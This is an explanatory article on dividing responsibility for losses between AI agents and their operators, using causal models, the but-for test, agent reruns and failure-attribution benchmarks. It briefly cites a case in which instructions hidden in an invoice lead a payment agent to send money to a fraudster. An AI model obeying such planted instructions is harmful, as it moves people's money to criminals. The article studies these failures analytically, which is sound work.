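# Dividing responsibility for an outcome between an AI system and its operators: actual causation and graded measures

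## The question, the parties and the causal model

Responsibility attribution is the task of working out which of several parties caused an outcome and how much responsibility to assign to each. Lawyers and philosophers have long argued over how to do it, and since about 2001 computer scientists have added formal definitions of cause and numerical measures of responsibility. AI agents, which carry out multi-step tasks with little supervision, make the task harder because they rarely act alone. People decide what an agent is allowed to access, connect it to accounts and tools, and either check its output or approve it unchecked. These people and their organisation are the agent's operators. When something goes wrong, the operators and the AI system are all parties to the outcome, and the question is how much control each had.

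A company uses an AI agent to prepare payments. An engineer removes the limit on how much the agent may pay out in one transfer. The agent then proposes a payment above the old limit to a fraudster, a reviewer approves it, and the company loses the money. The loss would not have happened if the engineer had kept the limit, if the agent had not proposed the payment, or if the reviewer had refused it. How much of the loss is the AI agent responsible for? The same facts could support at least three answers: a third, because three parties acted; all of it, because only the agent picked the fraudster's account; or none, because the agent is a tool that people set up.

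Albu (2026) reported in *Citi and Bank of America restrict AI agents from accessing accounts* that in October 2026 Bank of America was limiting agents' access to consumer deposits until it had settled who is liable for the payments they authorise. The bank also wanted a human to approve money leaving an account, which is the reviewer's job in the example. *AI is Becoming a Fraud Intermediary. Are Payment Rules Ready?*, a December 2026 commentary from the British security think tank RUSI, describes a similar case with no reviewer. A small business lets an agent settle invoices below £1,000, a fraudster hides instructions in the text of an invoice, and the agent sends the money to the fraudster's account.

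### Kinds of responsibility

People who disagree about the loss may be using "responsible" in different senses. The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart showed this in 1968 with a story about a sea captain, retold in the encyclopedia article *Responsibility*. The captain maintained that winter storms were responsible for the loss of his ship. A criminal court found him responsible for negligent conduct, a civil court held him responsible for the loss of life and property, and he was also morally responsible for the deaths.

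*Unravelling Responsibility for AI* (Porter, Ryan and colleagues, 2023) adapts Hart's senses of responsibility to AI systems and keeps four. The table applies these four to the payment example. Its questions follow the Edinburgh Declaration on Responsibility for Responsible AI, as *Bad, mad, and cooked* (2022) lists them.

| Kind | Question | In the payment example | Can the AI agent bear it? |
|---|---|---|---|
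| Causal responsibility | What made the loss happen? | Removing the limit, proposing the payment, approving it | Yes |
| Role responsibility | Whose duty was it to do something? | The reviewer had to check payments | Tasks only, no moral or legal duties |
| Moral responsibility | Who is answerable? | Anyone who could have chosen otherwise and foreseen the loss | No |
| Legal liability | Who must pay or face punishment? | Depends on contract, statute and fault | No |

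The last column gives the position of Porter and colleagues. No legal system treats an AI system as a legal person, and on their view an AI system is not a moral agent either, because it cannot choose not to act as it does. Other philosophers reach the same conclusion by arguing that AI systems lack sentience, consciousness or understanding. The measures of responsibility do not depend on any of these arguments, because the measures start from causal responsibility, and something can be a cause without having an inner life.

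Assigning an AI agent a causal share of the lost money does not imply that it is a moral agent. *Cause, Responsibility, and Blame* (Halpern, 2014) describes a forest so wet that it burns only if lightning strikes and an arsonist also drops a match. Both are causes of the fire, and a formula that scores them on causal grounds alone gives them the same score, even though lightning is not a moral agent.

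Such a share does not relieve the humans of any responsibility. Porter and colleagues warn that companies can use talk of "transferring" responsibility to an AI system to avoid their own duties. California has barred one such argument since January 2026. Under *Civil Code section 1714.46*, as reproduced by Public.Law, a defendant who developed, modified or used an AI system may not plead that the system caused the harm autonomously, even if that is a fair description of events. The defendant may still bring evidence about causation and about the fault of others.

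A party must usually have caused a loss to be liable for it, but causation alone is not enough. For negligence, the claimant must show that the defendant owed a duty of care and breached it, that the breach caused the harm, and that the harm fell within the scope of the duty. An engineer who removed the payment limit because a manager reasonably told them to could be a cause of the loss without having breached any duty. Moral responsibility also requires more than causation. *Responsibility of AI Systems* (Dastani and Yazdanpanah, 2022) takes three conditions from the philosophers Braham and van Hees: the party must be an autonomous, intentional agent able to tell right from wrong, its action must have caused the outcome, and it must have had a reasonable opportunity to act otherwise. A causal measure helps assess only the second condition.

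Liability can also differ from causation in the other direction, when one party bears a loss regardless of what the others contributed. Collins (2026), in *Major US banks crack down on AI agent use by customers*, reported that large American banks were telling customers to bear the loss themselves if their AI agent makes a mistake or is hacked. In Britain, according to RUSI, the small business's refund may depend on what its owner consented to when authorising the agent, and the rules on this are unclear. After an Uber test vehicle killed Elaine Herzberg in Arizona in 2018, only the safety driver was held criminally liable, although Porter and colleagues count missing safeguards in the vehicle among the contributing factors. They use the case to illustrate a "liability sink", the tendency of legal consequences to fall on the nearest human. In the payment example, the nearest human is the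 reviewer.

### A causal model of the payment

To say what would have happened if someone had acted differently, we need to know how the events depend on one another. A causal model describes this with a set of variables and an equation for each variable that gives its value in terms of the others. We need four variables to model the payment.

- L = 1 if the engineer removes the payment limit, and 0 if the limit stays.
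- A = 1 if the AI agent proposes the fraudulent payment, and 0 if it does not.
- R = 1 if the reviewer approves what the agent proposes, and 0 if the reviewer rejects it.
- O = 1 if the company loses the money, and 0 if it does not.

The equation for the outcome is

O = L ∧ A ∧ R

where ∧ means "and". The company loses the money only when all three actions take the value 1. Halpern's wet forest has the same structure with two causes in place of three.

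An equation in a causal model works in one direction. Halpern compares the equals sign to an assignment in a programming language. The values of L, A and R determine the value of O, but setting O does not change the actions. The model can therefore represent that the approval can bring about the loss, but not the reverse.

The three actions have their own causes, such as the engineer's workload, the agent's training and what the reviewer had learned to expect. The basic model takes these causes as given and represents them with three background variables, U_L, U_A and U_R, using the equations L = U_L, A = U_A and R = U_R. A context assigns a value to each background variable. In the context of the incident all three equal 1, so L, A and R equal 1, and O = 1 ∧ 1 ∧ 1 = 1. Because the model has no feedback loops, each context determines exactly one value for every variable.

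Nothing that belongs to the context can count as a cause in the model. The loss would not have happened without the fraudster, but the model has no variable for the fraudster's conduct, so it cannot identify the fraudster as a cause. Halpern accepts this result. On his account, causes are relative to a model, and disputes about causes are often disputes about which model describes the situation better. Leaving the fraudster out is reasonable when dividing responsibility between an AI system and its operators, though a prosecutor would include the fraudster.

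An intervention sets a variable to a chosen value and recomputes everything that depends on it. Suppose one wants to know what would have happened had the agent not proposed the payment. The steps are:

1. Keep the context of the incident, with U_L, U_A and U_R all equal to 1.
2. Delete the equation A = U_A and write A = 0 in its place.
3. Leave the other equations alone, so that L = 1 and R = 1.
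4. Recompute the outcome: O = 1 ∧ 0 ∧ 1 = 0.

The result is a counterfactual, a statement about what would have happened under a change that did not occur. Here, the counterfactual is that the company would have kept its money if the agent had not proposed the payment. In Halpern's notation, this is [A ← 0](O = 0), and it is true or false only relative to a model and a context.

Intervening on a variable differs from learning its value. An auditor who learns that the company lost nothing can infer that at least one of the three actions did not happen. If the bank instead recovers the money, that is an intervention that sets O to 0 and leaves L, A and R at 1. The engineer still removed the limit, and the reviewer still approved a fraudulent payment.

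Repeating the calculation for each action gives the following values.

| Intervention | L | A | R | O |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (the incident itself) | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| L ← 0: the limit stays | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| A ← 0: no fraudulent proposal | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| R ← 0: the reviewer rejects the payment | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

In the basic model, R = 1 means that the reviewer would approve the fraudulent payment if the agent proposed it, so R keeps the value 1 in the row for A ← 0, where there is no such payment to approve. The model also has the agent propose the payment whether or not the engineer removed the limit. Both assumptions are simplifications, and a model in which one party reacts to another needs different equations.

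### The but-for test

The oldest test of causation requires only the counterfactuals in the table. An action is a but-for cause of an outcome if both occurred and the outcome would not have occurred without the action. Halpern traces the idea to David Hume, who wrote in 1748 that "if the first object had not been, the second never had existed", and calls the test perhaps the most widely used one in tort cases. The test applies to particular events. Dastani and Yazdanpanah contrast general causal claims, such as that smoking causes cancer, with claims about particular events, such as that a certain driver caused a certain accident. Only the second kind bears on who caused this company's loss.

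In the causal model, an action is a but-for cause of the loss if switching it to its alternative value, with the rest of the context unchanged, changes O from 1 to 0. This is true of the engineer's change (L), the agent's proposal (A) and the reviewer's approval (R).

American courts use the test in this way and expect it to identify more than one cause. The Ninth Circuit's *10.3 Civil Rights—Title VII—Disparate Treatment—“Because of” Defined* (2022), a model jury instruction for discrimination cases, describes the test as a direction to "change one thing at a time and see if the outcome changes". It gives the example of a collision that happens both because one driver runs a red light and because the other fails to signal a turn. Each failure is a but-for cause, since a but-for cause need not be the sole or even a primary cause.

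The but-for test is not enough to divide the loss, because each of the three parties passes it and it does not measure how much each contributed. Measuring each party's part by the loss it could have prevented does not solve this. Each could have prevented all of it, so the three parts add up to three times the money that went missing. If the bank's own fraud filter also had to miss the payment, the equation would become O = L ∧ A ∧ R ∧ B, with B = 1 when the filter misses it. The AI agent would still pass the test, as it would with twenty safeguards in the chain or with none. An equal split into thirds is possible, but it depends on a separate rule that but-for causes share equally, and someone has to argue for that rule.

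### From causes to numbers

The but-for test also fails when two actions would each have been enough on their own, and the graded measures grew out of work on this problem. Halpern and the computer scientist Judea Pearl published a definition of cause for such cases in 2001 and revised it in 2005. In 2004 Chockler and Halpern, in *Responsibility and Blame*, built on it to define degrees of responsibility and blame, so that one cause could count for more than another.

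The definitions cover less than those names suggest. Chockler and Halpern deliberately left out intentions and alternative courses of action, though they thought both necessary for moral questions. They said "degree of criticality" might have been a better name for their degree of responsibility. They also noted that American tort law often works differently. When two people break a $100 bottle together, its owner may be able to recover the full $100 from whichever can pay.

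The approach is still in use. *Counterfactual Reasoning for Causal Responsibility Attribution in Probabilistic Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) carries it over to groups of agents whose actions have uncertain results. Du and Chen (2026), in *Audita*, apply it to incidents that involve AI planners, robots and human supervisors. They report causation separately from duty, breach and harm, and they state that their degrees are not shares and need not add up to one. An analyst who wants to say how much of the lost money lies with the AI agent therefore has several steps to go through:

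1. Model the incident, and choose a default action for each party, meaning what one assumes it would have done instead.
2. Test which actions are actual causes, using a definition that also covers the cases where the but-for test fails.
3. Compute a degree of responsibility for each cause, a number from 0 to 1 that is lower the more one must change before the outcome depends on that action.
4. Allow for what each party knew, or should have known, before it acted.
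5. Turn the results into shares that add up to one.
6. Separate the influence the AI agent added from the influence it passed on from its operators.
7. Measure influence over many decisions, because responsibility for one lost payment can differ from control over payments in general.

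## Modelling an incident and estimating what would have happened otherwise

The causal model of the lost payment has one variable for each of three actions, but many more decisions led to the loss. A developer trained the AI agent. Someone at the company wrote its system prompt, the standing instructions it receives at the start of every task. Others gave it access to the account, decided which payments would trigger an alert, and designed the screen where the reviewer approves payments. The analyst must choose which of these decisions to make variables and which to leave in the context, and this choice can change the result more than the choice of formula.

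### Which decisions become variables

Suppose the engineer removed the payment limit two months before the loss, and the analyst looks only at the day of the loss. The missing limit then looks fixed, so the analyst leaves it in the context. L always equals 1, and the equation O = L ∧ A ∧ R reduces to O = A ∧ R. The engineer cannot receive any responsibility because the model no longer includes them. If the analyst also treats the approval as fixed, because reviewers at this company approve nearly everything, the equation reduces to O = A. The table shows the loss split equally among the but-for causes in each model.

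| Variables in the model | Equation | Engineer | AI agent | Reviewer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L, A, R | O = L ∧ A ∧ R | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| A, R | O = A ∧ R | 0 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| A | O = A | 0 | 1 | 0 |

The agent did the same thing in all three rows. A sensible rule is to include a decision, however old, if one of the parties made it, could have made it differently, and might have changed the outcome by doing so.

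Under this rule, the system prompt and the agent's permissions get variables. Monitoring should get one too, though it is easy to miss because the failure is usually an omission, such as not setting an alert for large transfers to new accounts. The analyst can treat the omission like any other action by using a variable M that equals 1 when there is no alert. Whether training needs a variable depends on the parties. In a dispute between the company and its reviewer, training can stay in the context, since its effects appear through the agent's variable A. If the company wants to recover the money from the developer, training needs its own variable. Splitting one person's work into several variables can change that person's share of responsibility, so the analyst needs a reason for each split.

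### When the AI system is a party

A simple script that pays every invoice would also have a variable in the model, but few people would call the script a party. It is a mechanism, and whoever wrote or installed it is responsible for what it does. *Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) offers a test that could tell the two cases apart. It defines an agent as a system that would change its policy, the rule by which it turns observations into actions, if its actions had different effects.

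"Discovering Agents" illustrates its test for agency with a mouse that can go left or right to look for cheese. The mouse ends up on the side it chose with probability 0.75 and otherwise slips to the other side. The cheese is on the right with probability 0.9. Going right therefore gets the cheese with probability 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.70, and going left gets it with probability 0.30. If an experimenter lowers the probability that the cheese is on the right to 0.1, these two chances of success swap. A mouse that has the chance to learn about the change will start going left, so it counts as an agent.

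Kenton and colleagues formalise this by giving each ordinary variable a second variable, its mechanism, which specifies how the ordinary variable depends on the others. The mouse's choice on one occasion is an ordinary variable, and its habit of going right is the mechanism. A system is an agent if changing the mechanism that governs the effects of its actions also changes the mechanism that governs its choices. Moving the cheese once, without the mouse's knowledge, does not test for this, because the mouse has no opportunity to adapt.

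A thermostat fails the test because it would go on operating a heater as before if someone rewired the heater to cool the room. The thermostat together with its design process passes, because the designers would have built a different thermostat had they known about the change. Kenton and colleagues draw the same distinction for most systems trained by reinforcement learning, in which a program learns from rewards. The policy is frozen after training, so the training process is an agent but the trained policy generally is not.

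A language model's weights usually don't change while it works, but the model can respond to what it reads. An analyst could therefore run the payment agent on the same invoices under two sets of instructions, one saying that a human checks every transfer and one saying that transfers are final. If the agent verifies account details more often when told that transfers are final, it adapts to the effects of its actions, and there is a case for listing it as a party. If it behaves the same way under both, the developer and the operators are better candidates for listing.

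*Measuring Goal-Directedness* (2024) points out a weakness in the test, which is that Kenton and colleagues do not define what makes a variable a mechanism. One can write the same causal model with or without mechanism variables, and their procedure finds an agent only in the version that has them. The result therefore depends partly on the modeller, as it does with the choice of variables. Including mechanism variables affects only which party is held responsible for A, not the arithmetic, since A is a variable either way.

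### Default actions

Judging whether an action made a difference requires knowing what would have happened in its place. The engineer's default action is to leave the limit alone, but the reviewer has at least two plausible defaults. If the default is to reject the payment, the approval was a but-for cause of the loss. If the default is that there is no reviewer, and the company's software pays unreviewed proposals automatically, the money would have been lost anyway and the approval made no difference.

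There are more possible baselines for the AI agent. Suppose it proposes the fraudulent payment in 90 of 100 runs on this invoice, an earlier version of the model does so in 60 of 100, and a careful clerk would do so in 5 of 100. When L and R are both 1, the agent's proposal alone determines whether the company loses the money.

| Default action for the agent | Chance of loss under the default | Reduction from the actual outcome |
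|---|---|---|
| Proposes nothing | 0% | 100 points |
| Acts as a careful clerk would | 5% | 95 points |
| Acts as the earlier version would | 60% | 40 points |
| Runs again unchanged | 90% | 10 points |

All four numbers are correct, but they measure different things. Running the agent again shows how much of the loss was due to bad luck. Comparing it with a clerk shows what the company lost by using this agent for the job. That comparison also introduces a standard for how the work should be done, much as negligence law compares a defendant with a reasonable person. The analyst should set the defaults before computing anything and use comparable ones for humans and AI. Comparing the reviewer with an ideal reviewer, but the agent only with itself, would shift responsibility for the loss onto the reviewer.

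### Several models can fit the same data

After choosing the variables and defaults, the analyst still has to work out what would have happened otherwise. This is easy in the payment model because the equations are certain. Real decisions involve chance, so even unlimited data may not determine the answer.

Suppose the company had switched off a warning that flags payments to new accounts. Would the reviewer have rejected the payment if the warning had been on? Tests show that half of reviewers approve such payments with the warning and half approve them without it. At least two causal models fit these results:

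- Half of reviewers are trusting and half are suspicious, and everyone ignores the warning. A reviewer who approved without the warning would also have approved with it.
- Half of reviewers reject a payment when they see the warning and approve it otherwise. The other half approve only when they see it, because they take it as a sign that the software has checked the account. A reviewer who approved without the warning would have rejected the payment with it.

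Switching off the warning did not cause the loss in the first model, though it was a but-for cause in the second. More tests of this kind cannot show which model is right, because each reviewer can see a given payment for the first time only once, either with the warning or without it.

Triantafyllou, Singla and Radanovic (2022), in *Actual Causality and Responsibility Attribution in Decentralized Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes*, describe the same problem for groups of agents that act over many steps with incomplete information. Several causal models can reproduce all the observed probabilities and still imply different counterfactuals. In their experiments they choose among them by using Gumbel-max models, which Oberst and Sontag introduced for this purpose. In such a model each option j has a probability p_j and a random number g_j drawn from a bell-like curve called the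 Gumbel distribution. The outcome is the option with the largest value of

log p_j + g_j.

To compute a counterfactual, one keeps the random numbers that fit what happened, changes the probabilities to those under the intervention, and finds the largest value again. The outcome can then switch to another option only if the intervention multiplied that option's probability by a larger factor than it multiplied the probability of the actual outcome, a property called counterfactual stability. In the example, the warning changes no probabilities, so a Gumbel-max model implies that the reviewer would have approved anyway.

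The assumption also matters when the warning works. Suppose 80 of 100 reviewers approve the payment without the warning and 40 of 100 approve with it. Of the 80, at most 40 would still approve with the warning. At least 20 would, because only 20 reviewers reject the payment without the warning, so at most 20 of the 40 approvals can come from them. Between 40 and 60 of the 80 would therefore have changed their minds, and the chance that the warning would have stopped this reviewer is between 50% and 75%. A Gumbel-max model gives exactly 50%, because in that model the warning never causes anyone to approve.

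*Counterfactual Effect Decomposition in Multi-Agent Sequential Decision Making* (Triantafyllou, Sukovic and colleagues, 2024) instead assumes noise monotonicity. This means that the possible outcomes can be ordered so that a higher value of the random factor never leads to a lower outcome, whatever the circumstances. For a yes-or-no decision, this assumption also gives 50% in the example. With three or more options, it can give a different answer from a Gumbel-max model. Observations cannot refute the assumption, because every pattern of observed behaviour fits some noise-monotonic model. The assumption restricts only what the model implies about events that did not happen.

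They also assume that the random factors behind different decisions are independent. In the payment example, this assumption would be false if one manager had pressed the engineer to remove the limit and the reviewer to work faster. In their own example, a clinician treats a simulated patient with sepsis on an AI assistant's advice, and the treatment fails. They estimate an 82% likelihood that it would have succeeded if the clinician had overridden the AI at step 10 and given drugs to raise blood pressure instead of mechanical ventilation. An analyst who quotes that figure should also state the assumptions, or give a range like the 50% to 75% above.

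### Rerunning the AI agent

Nobody has an equation for how a language model decides to pay a fraudster, but an analyst can put the model back in the same situation and let it decide again. Shah (2026), in *Causal Agent Replay*, turns this into a method. It treats a run as a causal model in which each action depends on everything the AI agent could see at that point: the system prompt, the descriptions of its tools and the full message history. The method goes as follows:

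1. Record each action, each tool result and the final outcome, scored from 0 to 1.
2. Pick a step and keep every earlier step as it was.
3. Let the same model choose its action at that step again, from the same information.
4. Let it continue to the end, choosing every later action afresh.
5. Repeat many times, and compare the proportion of bad outcomes with what happened in the original run.

Shah reports each shift in outcomes with a confidence interval. Besides resampling a step, an investigator can also force a particular action, replace a tool result, edit the message history, or swap in another model from some step onwards. These interventions help divide responsibility because some of them correspond to decisions by different parties. Editing the system prompt tests a choice the operators made, and swapping the model tests their choice of agent.

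Step 4 creates a difficulty. Suppose the payment agent reads the invoice, decides to pay the account named in it, and submits the proposal. The decision is wrong in 60% of draws, while reading the invoice and submitting the proposal are routine.

| Step resampled | Steps the agent takes afresh | Chance of loss | Shift from the original run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading | Reading, deciding, submitting | 60% | 40 points |
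| Deciding | Deciding, submitting | 60% | 40 points |
| Submitting | Submitting | 100% | 0 points |

Reading the invoice seems to matter as much as the decision only because resampling that step gives the agent another chance to decide well. To address this, Shah locates the cause at the latest step whose confidence interval excludes zero. Here that step is the decision, after which the agent no longer had a real chance of avoiding the loss. The submission executed the harmful payment, but it followed mechanically from the decision.

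This rule identifies only one step, so it misleads when two steps have to go wrong together. For such cases, Shah uses the Shapley value, which averages each step's contribution over every order in which the steps can be added. Shah checked both methods on artificial causal models with known answers. In a three-step model where only the middle step mattered, the single-step method found it. In a model where two steps had to fail jointly, their Shapley values were 0.44 and 0.45, and an irrelevant third step's was about 0. The total was 0.909, against a true value of 0.91. These checks show that the calculations work when the answer is known, but not how accurate the methods are on real incidents. Shah's demonstrations used simulated tools because a rerun cannot undo the effects of a real payment.

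Resampling also misses the causes of failures that happen in every run. If an agent always pays the fraudster, resampling any step produces the same action and no shift, so no step appears to have caused the payment. For such failures, the analyst has to force a different action or swap the model, and so has to choose a default.

### How accurate automated attribution is

Rerunning takes a lot of compute, and most automated tools skip it. They give the log of a failed run to a language model and ask which step went wrong. *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual* (Pakhomov and Nijkamp, 2026) argues that reading a finished log is not enough to tell whether something caused the failure or merely occurred alongside it.

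The first benchmark for the task, Who&When, appeared in 2025 and contains 184 logs of failed runs by AI systems, most of them teams of agents. Experts read each log and agreed on the responsible agent and on the decisive error, the earliest step whose correction would have made the run succeed. This definition is counterfactual, but the labels rest on the experts' judgement of what a correction would have done. According to Shah, the best early methods named the right step only about 14% of the time. *DCFA* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) cites average accuracy of around 15% on logs of ten steps, falling to nearly 0% on logs approaching a hundred.

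Methods from 2026 do much better. *DeFA* (Deng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) first has a language model map which steps used information from which earlier steps, then traces suspicious steps back to their sources and forward to their effects. *Cascade Failure Attribution for Multi-Agent Systems* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) trains a filter on successful runs, keeps the 20% of steps that look most unusual along with their neighbours, and gives only those to the language model. *Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (Liao, Zhai and colleagues, 2026) traces how errors spread and looks for loops in which agents repeat themselves. A language model then judges, without rerunning the run, which correction would have rescued it.

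| Method | Test set | Right agent | Right step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deng and colleagues | Who&When, all logs | 72.3% | 52.7% |
| Zhang and colleagues | Who&When, all logs | 72.3% | 50.0% |
| Liao and colleagues | Who&When, 126 logs from automatically generated systems | 66.7% | 50.0% |
| Liao and colleagues | Who&When, 58 logs from a hand-built system | 74.1% | 32.8% |
| Deng and colleagues | Who&When Pro, 300 text logs | 85.4% | 80.3% |

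The higher scores in the last row come from a different kind of failure. The 2026 benchmark *Who&When Pro* contains 12,326 failed runs, each made by replaying a successful run up to some point and then inserting an error. This makes the labels certain, but inserted errors can leave traces that natural ones do not. *Auditing Failure Attribution* (2026) found that models trained on the labels for one agent in the benchmark had learned to detect where that agent's reasoning stops. These models beat GPT-4.1 by 41 percentage points, but adding further reasoning after that point lowered their scores by up to 99 points.

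A step's position in the log can also reveal the answer. Naagarajan and Streif (2026), in *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution*, found that always naming the last step was correct 67% to 96% of the time on the data they tested. They then reran the failures in their own collection of customer-service tasks to look for a step after which success was impossible. Only 66 of 596 failures (11.1%) had one. In most of the others, the agent gave up while the task was still achievable. On failures with a confirmed decisive step, always naming the last step did little better than chance.

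A fairer test of a diagnosis is whether it leads to a repair. In *ReplayRCA*, Canale and Soulis (2026) restore a simulated back office to its state just before the step that a model identifies as the cause of the failure. They replace the agent's action with one the model proposes, then let the original agent continue, and repeat this five times. They do the same with the agent's original action and subtract that success rate, to exclude recoveries that would have happened anyway. The best of 13 models raised the success rate by 51.3 percentage points across 62 failures, though the differences between models were too small to rank them reliably. Five of the failures were not repaired by any model.

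Canale and Soulis caution that a repair can be effective without being made at the earliest cause. Likewise, rejecting the lost payment would have saved the money, but this does not mean that the trouble began with the reviewer. The answers in these benchmarks are also limited to a step in the run or the agent that took it. An engineer who removed a limit two months earlier cannot be an answer, so even a perfect score would not settle how to divide responsibility between the AI system and its operators.

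### Separating the agent's decisions from faults around it

*CausalLoss-Fin* (Sharma, 2026) measures what happens when the true cause is missing from the list of possible answers. It simulates agents that handle disputed or delayed payments while messages between financial systems arrive late, arrive twice or disappear. The agents are fixed procedures rather than language models, so Sharma can rerun any case with one message restored and everything else unchanged.

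Write Loss(p, w) for the money lost when policy p operates in world w. Let p be the agent's actual policy and w the world as it was. Let w₀ be the same world with every message delivered properly, and p* the best available policy that uses no inside information. Then

Loss(p, w) = [Loss(p, w) − Loss(p, w₀)] + [Loss(p, w₀) − Loss(p*, w₀)] + Loss(p*, w₀).

The first bracket is the effect of the faulty infrastructure. The second is the extra loss, in a fault-free world, from the agent acting worse than the best policy. The last term is the loss the best policy would still have had in that world. The intermediate terms cancel, so the three always add up to the total.

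In one case, an agent waits for confirmation that a customer has paid. The confirmation message is lost, so the agent never ships the goods and the merchant ends up $28 worse off. With all messages restored, the same agent causes no loss, so the entire $28 loss is attributable to the infrastructure. A method that can intervene only on the agent's steps attributes the loss to the agent, because shipping at the start would have led to a better outcome. But the agent had no evidence at that point that the customer had paid.

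Sharma created 545 cases with known causes, 365 of them due to infrastructure faults. The agent-only method attributed every case to the agent, including $114,383.40 in losses that the faults had caused. Repairing what the method identified recovered none of this loss, whereas repairing the smallest sufficient set of messages recovered all of it. The method could not have identified the infrastructure as a cause because its model had no variable for it. An analyst who leaves L in the context likewise cannot identify the engineer as a cause.

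The balance varied with the agent's policy when Sharma applied the formula to cases without planted causes.

| Agent's policy | Infrastructure | Agent's policy compared with the best | Loss under the best policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed rules | 75.1% | 10.2% | 14.7% |
| Reason, act, observe, repeat | 59.3% | 17.3% | 23.4% |
| Ship at the first sign of payment | −6.8% | 88.0% | 18.8% |

The negative number means that faults helped the hasty policy on balance, since a lost message sometimes stopped it from acting too early. Sharma therefore does not call these terms shares. They also depend on the reference policy, and a better one would move part of the loss from the last column to the middle one, making the agent look worse even though its behaviour was the same. The formula also doesn't identify who is responsible for the infrastructure. If the company's own staff maintained the message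 system, the infrastructure's part of the loss is attributable to the operators, but if a bank or a supplier ran it, that party has to be included in the division too.

### What the logs must record

Exact reruns were possible in Sharma's study because the simulation recorded everything that affected the outcome. Pakhomov and Nijkamp show how easily a log can omit something that does. They saved snapshots of a test environment at 24 points, using a fixed procedure in place of a language model. Tools in the environment failed at random, 5% of the time in one condition and 20% in the other. Copies restored from the same snapshot always matched one another, but they differed from the original run in 9 of 24 cases at the lower failure rate and 20 of 24 at the higher one. The snapshots had left out the current position in the random number sequence that determined which tools failed. Restoring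 that position removed every difference. The final scores had matched even without it, so comparing only outcomes would have missed the problem.

They conclude that an analyst should measure how well a restored run matches the original before drawing conclusions from it. For the payment agent, a usable log would need to include:

- the system prompt, tool descriptions, message history and invoice text, exactly as the agent received them;
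- the version of the model, its sampling settings and its output at each step;
- every tool result and the state of the payment system, including any random numbers it used;
- who changed the payment limit, when, and from what value;
- what the reviewer's screen showed, including any warnings, and how long the reviewer spent on the payment.

An exact rerun may be impossible even with a complete log. Shah notes that models hosted by a provider can give different answers to the same input even with randomness set to zero, because the arithmetic varies with how many requests the provider processes together. The analyst then has to compare groups of many reruns instead of single reruns. The provider may also have withdrawn the version of the model that made the payment.

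### Why human decisions cannot be rerun

Investigators can run the payment agent on the same invoice a hundred times with no memory of earlier attempts, but they can't do this with the reviewer. By the time of the investigation, the reviewer knows that the payment was fraudulent, and logs can't show what they were thinking that afternoon. If asked what they would have done had the screen shown a warning, they can only give an opinion formed in hindsight. Canale and Soulis found a large gap between hindsight and foresight even among AI supervisors. One of the models best at repairing failed runs afterwards was the worst of five at intervening while the runs were under way.

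A company can instead test other reviewers, showing the warning to some and not to others. This gives average approval rates, such as the 80% and 40% in the earlier example. For the reviewer who approved this payment, those rates only place the chance that the warning would have changed the decision between 50% and 75%, unless the analyst adds an assumption such as noise monotonicity. A language model could play the reviewer, but the result may depend on which model the analyst picks. When Naagarajan and Streif changed the model that played the customer in their tests, the score of one text-based method of detecting failures fell from 0.81 to 0.55, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing.

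An investigation can therefore collect hundreds of reruns of the AI agent but only one observation of each human decision. An analyst who keeps only the variables that can be rerun will drop the engineer and the reviewer from the model, which leaves O = A and assigns the whole loss to the agent. The model has to include the human decisions, with wider uncertainty ranges around their estimated effects.

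## Testing which actions caused the outcome

Once the model includes every relevant decision, the analyst can test which of them caused the loss. The but-for test is enough for the basic payment model, but it fails when something else would have produced the same loss.

Suppose the company also has a backup script that pays any approved invoice the AI agent has not paid by five o'clock. The engineer has already removed the limit and the reviewer has approved the invoice, so for now we can treat both actions as part of the context, which leaves three variables.

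- A = 1 if the AI agent pays the fraudster.
- B = 1 if the backup script pays the fraudster. Its equation is B = ¬A, where ¬ means "not".
- O = 1 if the company loses the money. Its equation is O = A ∨ B, where ∨ means "or".

The agent pays, so A = 1, B = 0 and O = 1. If the agent had not paid, B would have been 1 and the company would have lost the money anyway. The agent's payment therefore fails the but-for test, even though the agent sent the money.

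Philosophers call it pre-emption when two routes could each have produced the outcome, but one operated and blocked the other. In overdetermination, both routes operate, as when two reviewers approve a payment that needs only one approval. *A Computationally Feasible Framework for Causal Probabilistic Explanation* (2026) tests its method on both structures because a definition of cause has to handle them.

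### The Halpern-Pearl definition

Halpern and Pearl's solution is to apply the but-for test under a contingency, that is, with some other variables set to chosen values. The agent's payment makes a difference if one assumes that the script does not run. The difficulty is to say which contingencies are allowed, since a sufficiently strange one can make almost anything matter. Halpern (2015), in *A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality*, sets out three versions of the definition. In all of them, a set of actions X with values x is an actual cause of an outcome φ if it meets three conditions:

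- **AC1.** The actions and the outcome both happened.
- **AC2.** The outcome depends on the actions under an allowed contingency.
- **AC3.** No smaller part of X meets the first two conditions. Without this, dropping a lit cigarette and sneezing would together be a cause of a fire.

The versions differ only in AC2. The original, from 2001, divides the model's variables into two groups: Z, which contains X, and W, which the contingency may change. There must be alternative values x′ for X and some values w for W such that

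(a) [X ← x′, W ← w] ¬φ

(b) [X ← x, W ← w, Z′ ← z] φ holds for every subset Z′ of Z, where z stands for the actual values of the variables in Z′.

Part (a) is the but-for test under the contingency. Part (b) requires that, if the actions stay as they were, the outcome still occurs under the same contingency, even when any of the variables in Z are reset to their actual values.

The modified version of 2015 replaces both parts with one:

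[X ← x′, W ← w*] ¬φ, where w* stands for the actual values of W.

The contingency can now only hold variables at their actual values. This makes part (b) unnecessary, because keeping everything at its actual value always produces the actual outcome.

In the backup script example, the agent's payment is an actual cause under both versions. The candidate cause is A = 1, with B held at 0. With A = 0 the company keeps its money, which satisfies part (a), and with A = 1 it loses the money, which satisfies part (b). The modified version also allows this contingency because 0 is the actual value of B.

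They reach the same verdicts by different routes in the standard example of pre-emption. Suzy and Billy each throw a rock at a bottle. Suzy's rock arrives first and shatters it, and Billy's would have done so a moment later. The model needs variables for the throws (ST and BT), for whose rock hits the intact bottle (SH and BH) and for the bottle shattering (BS):

SH = ST, BH = BT ∧ ¬SH, BS = SH ∨ BH.

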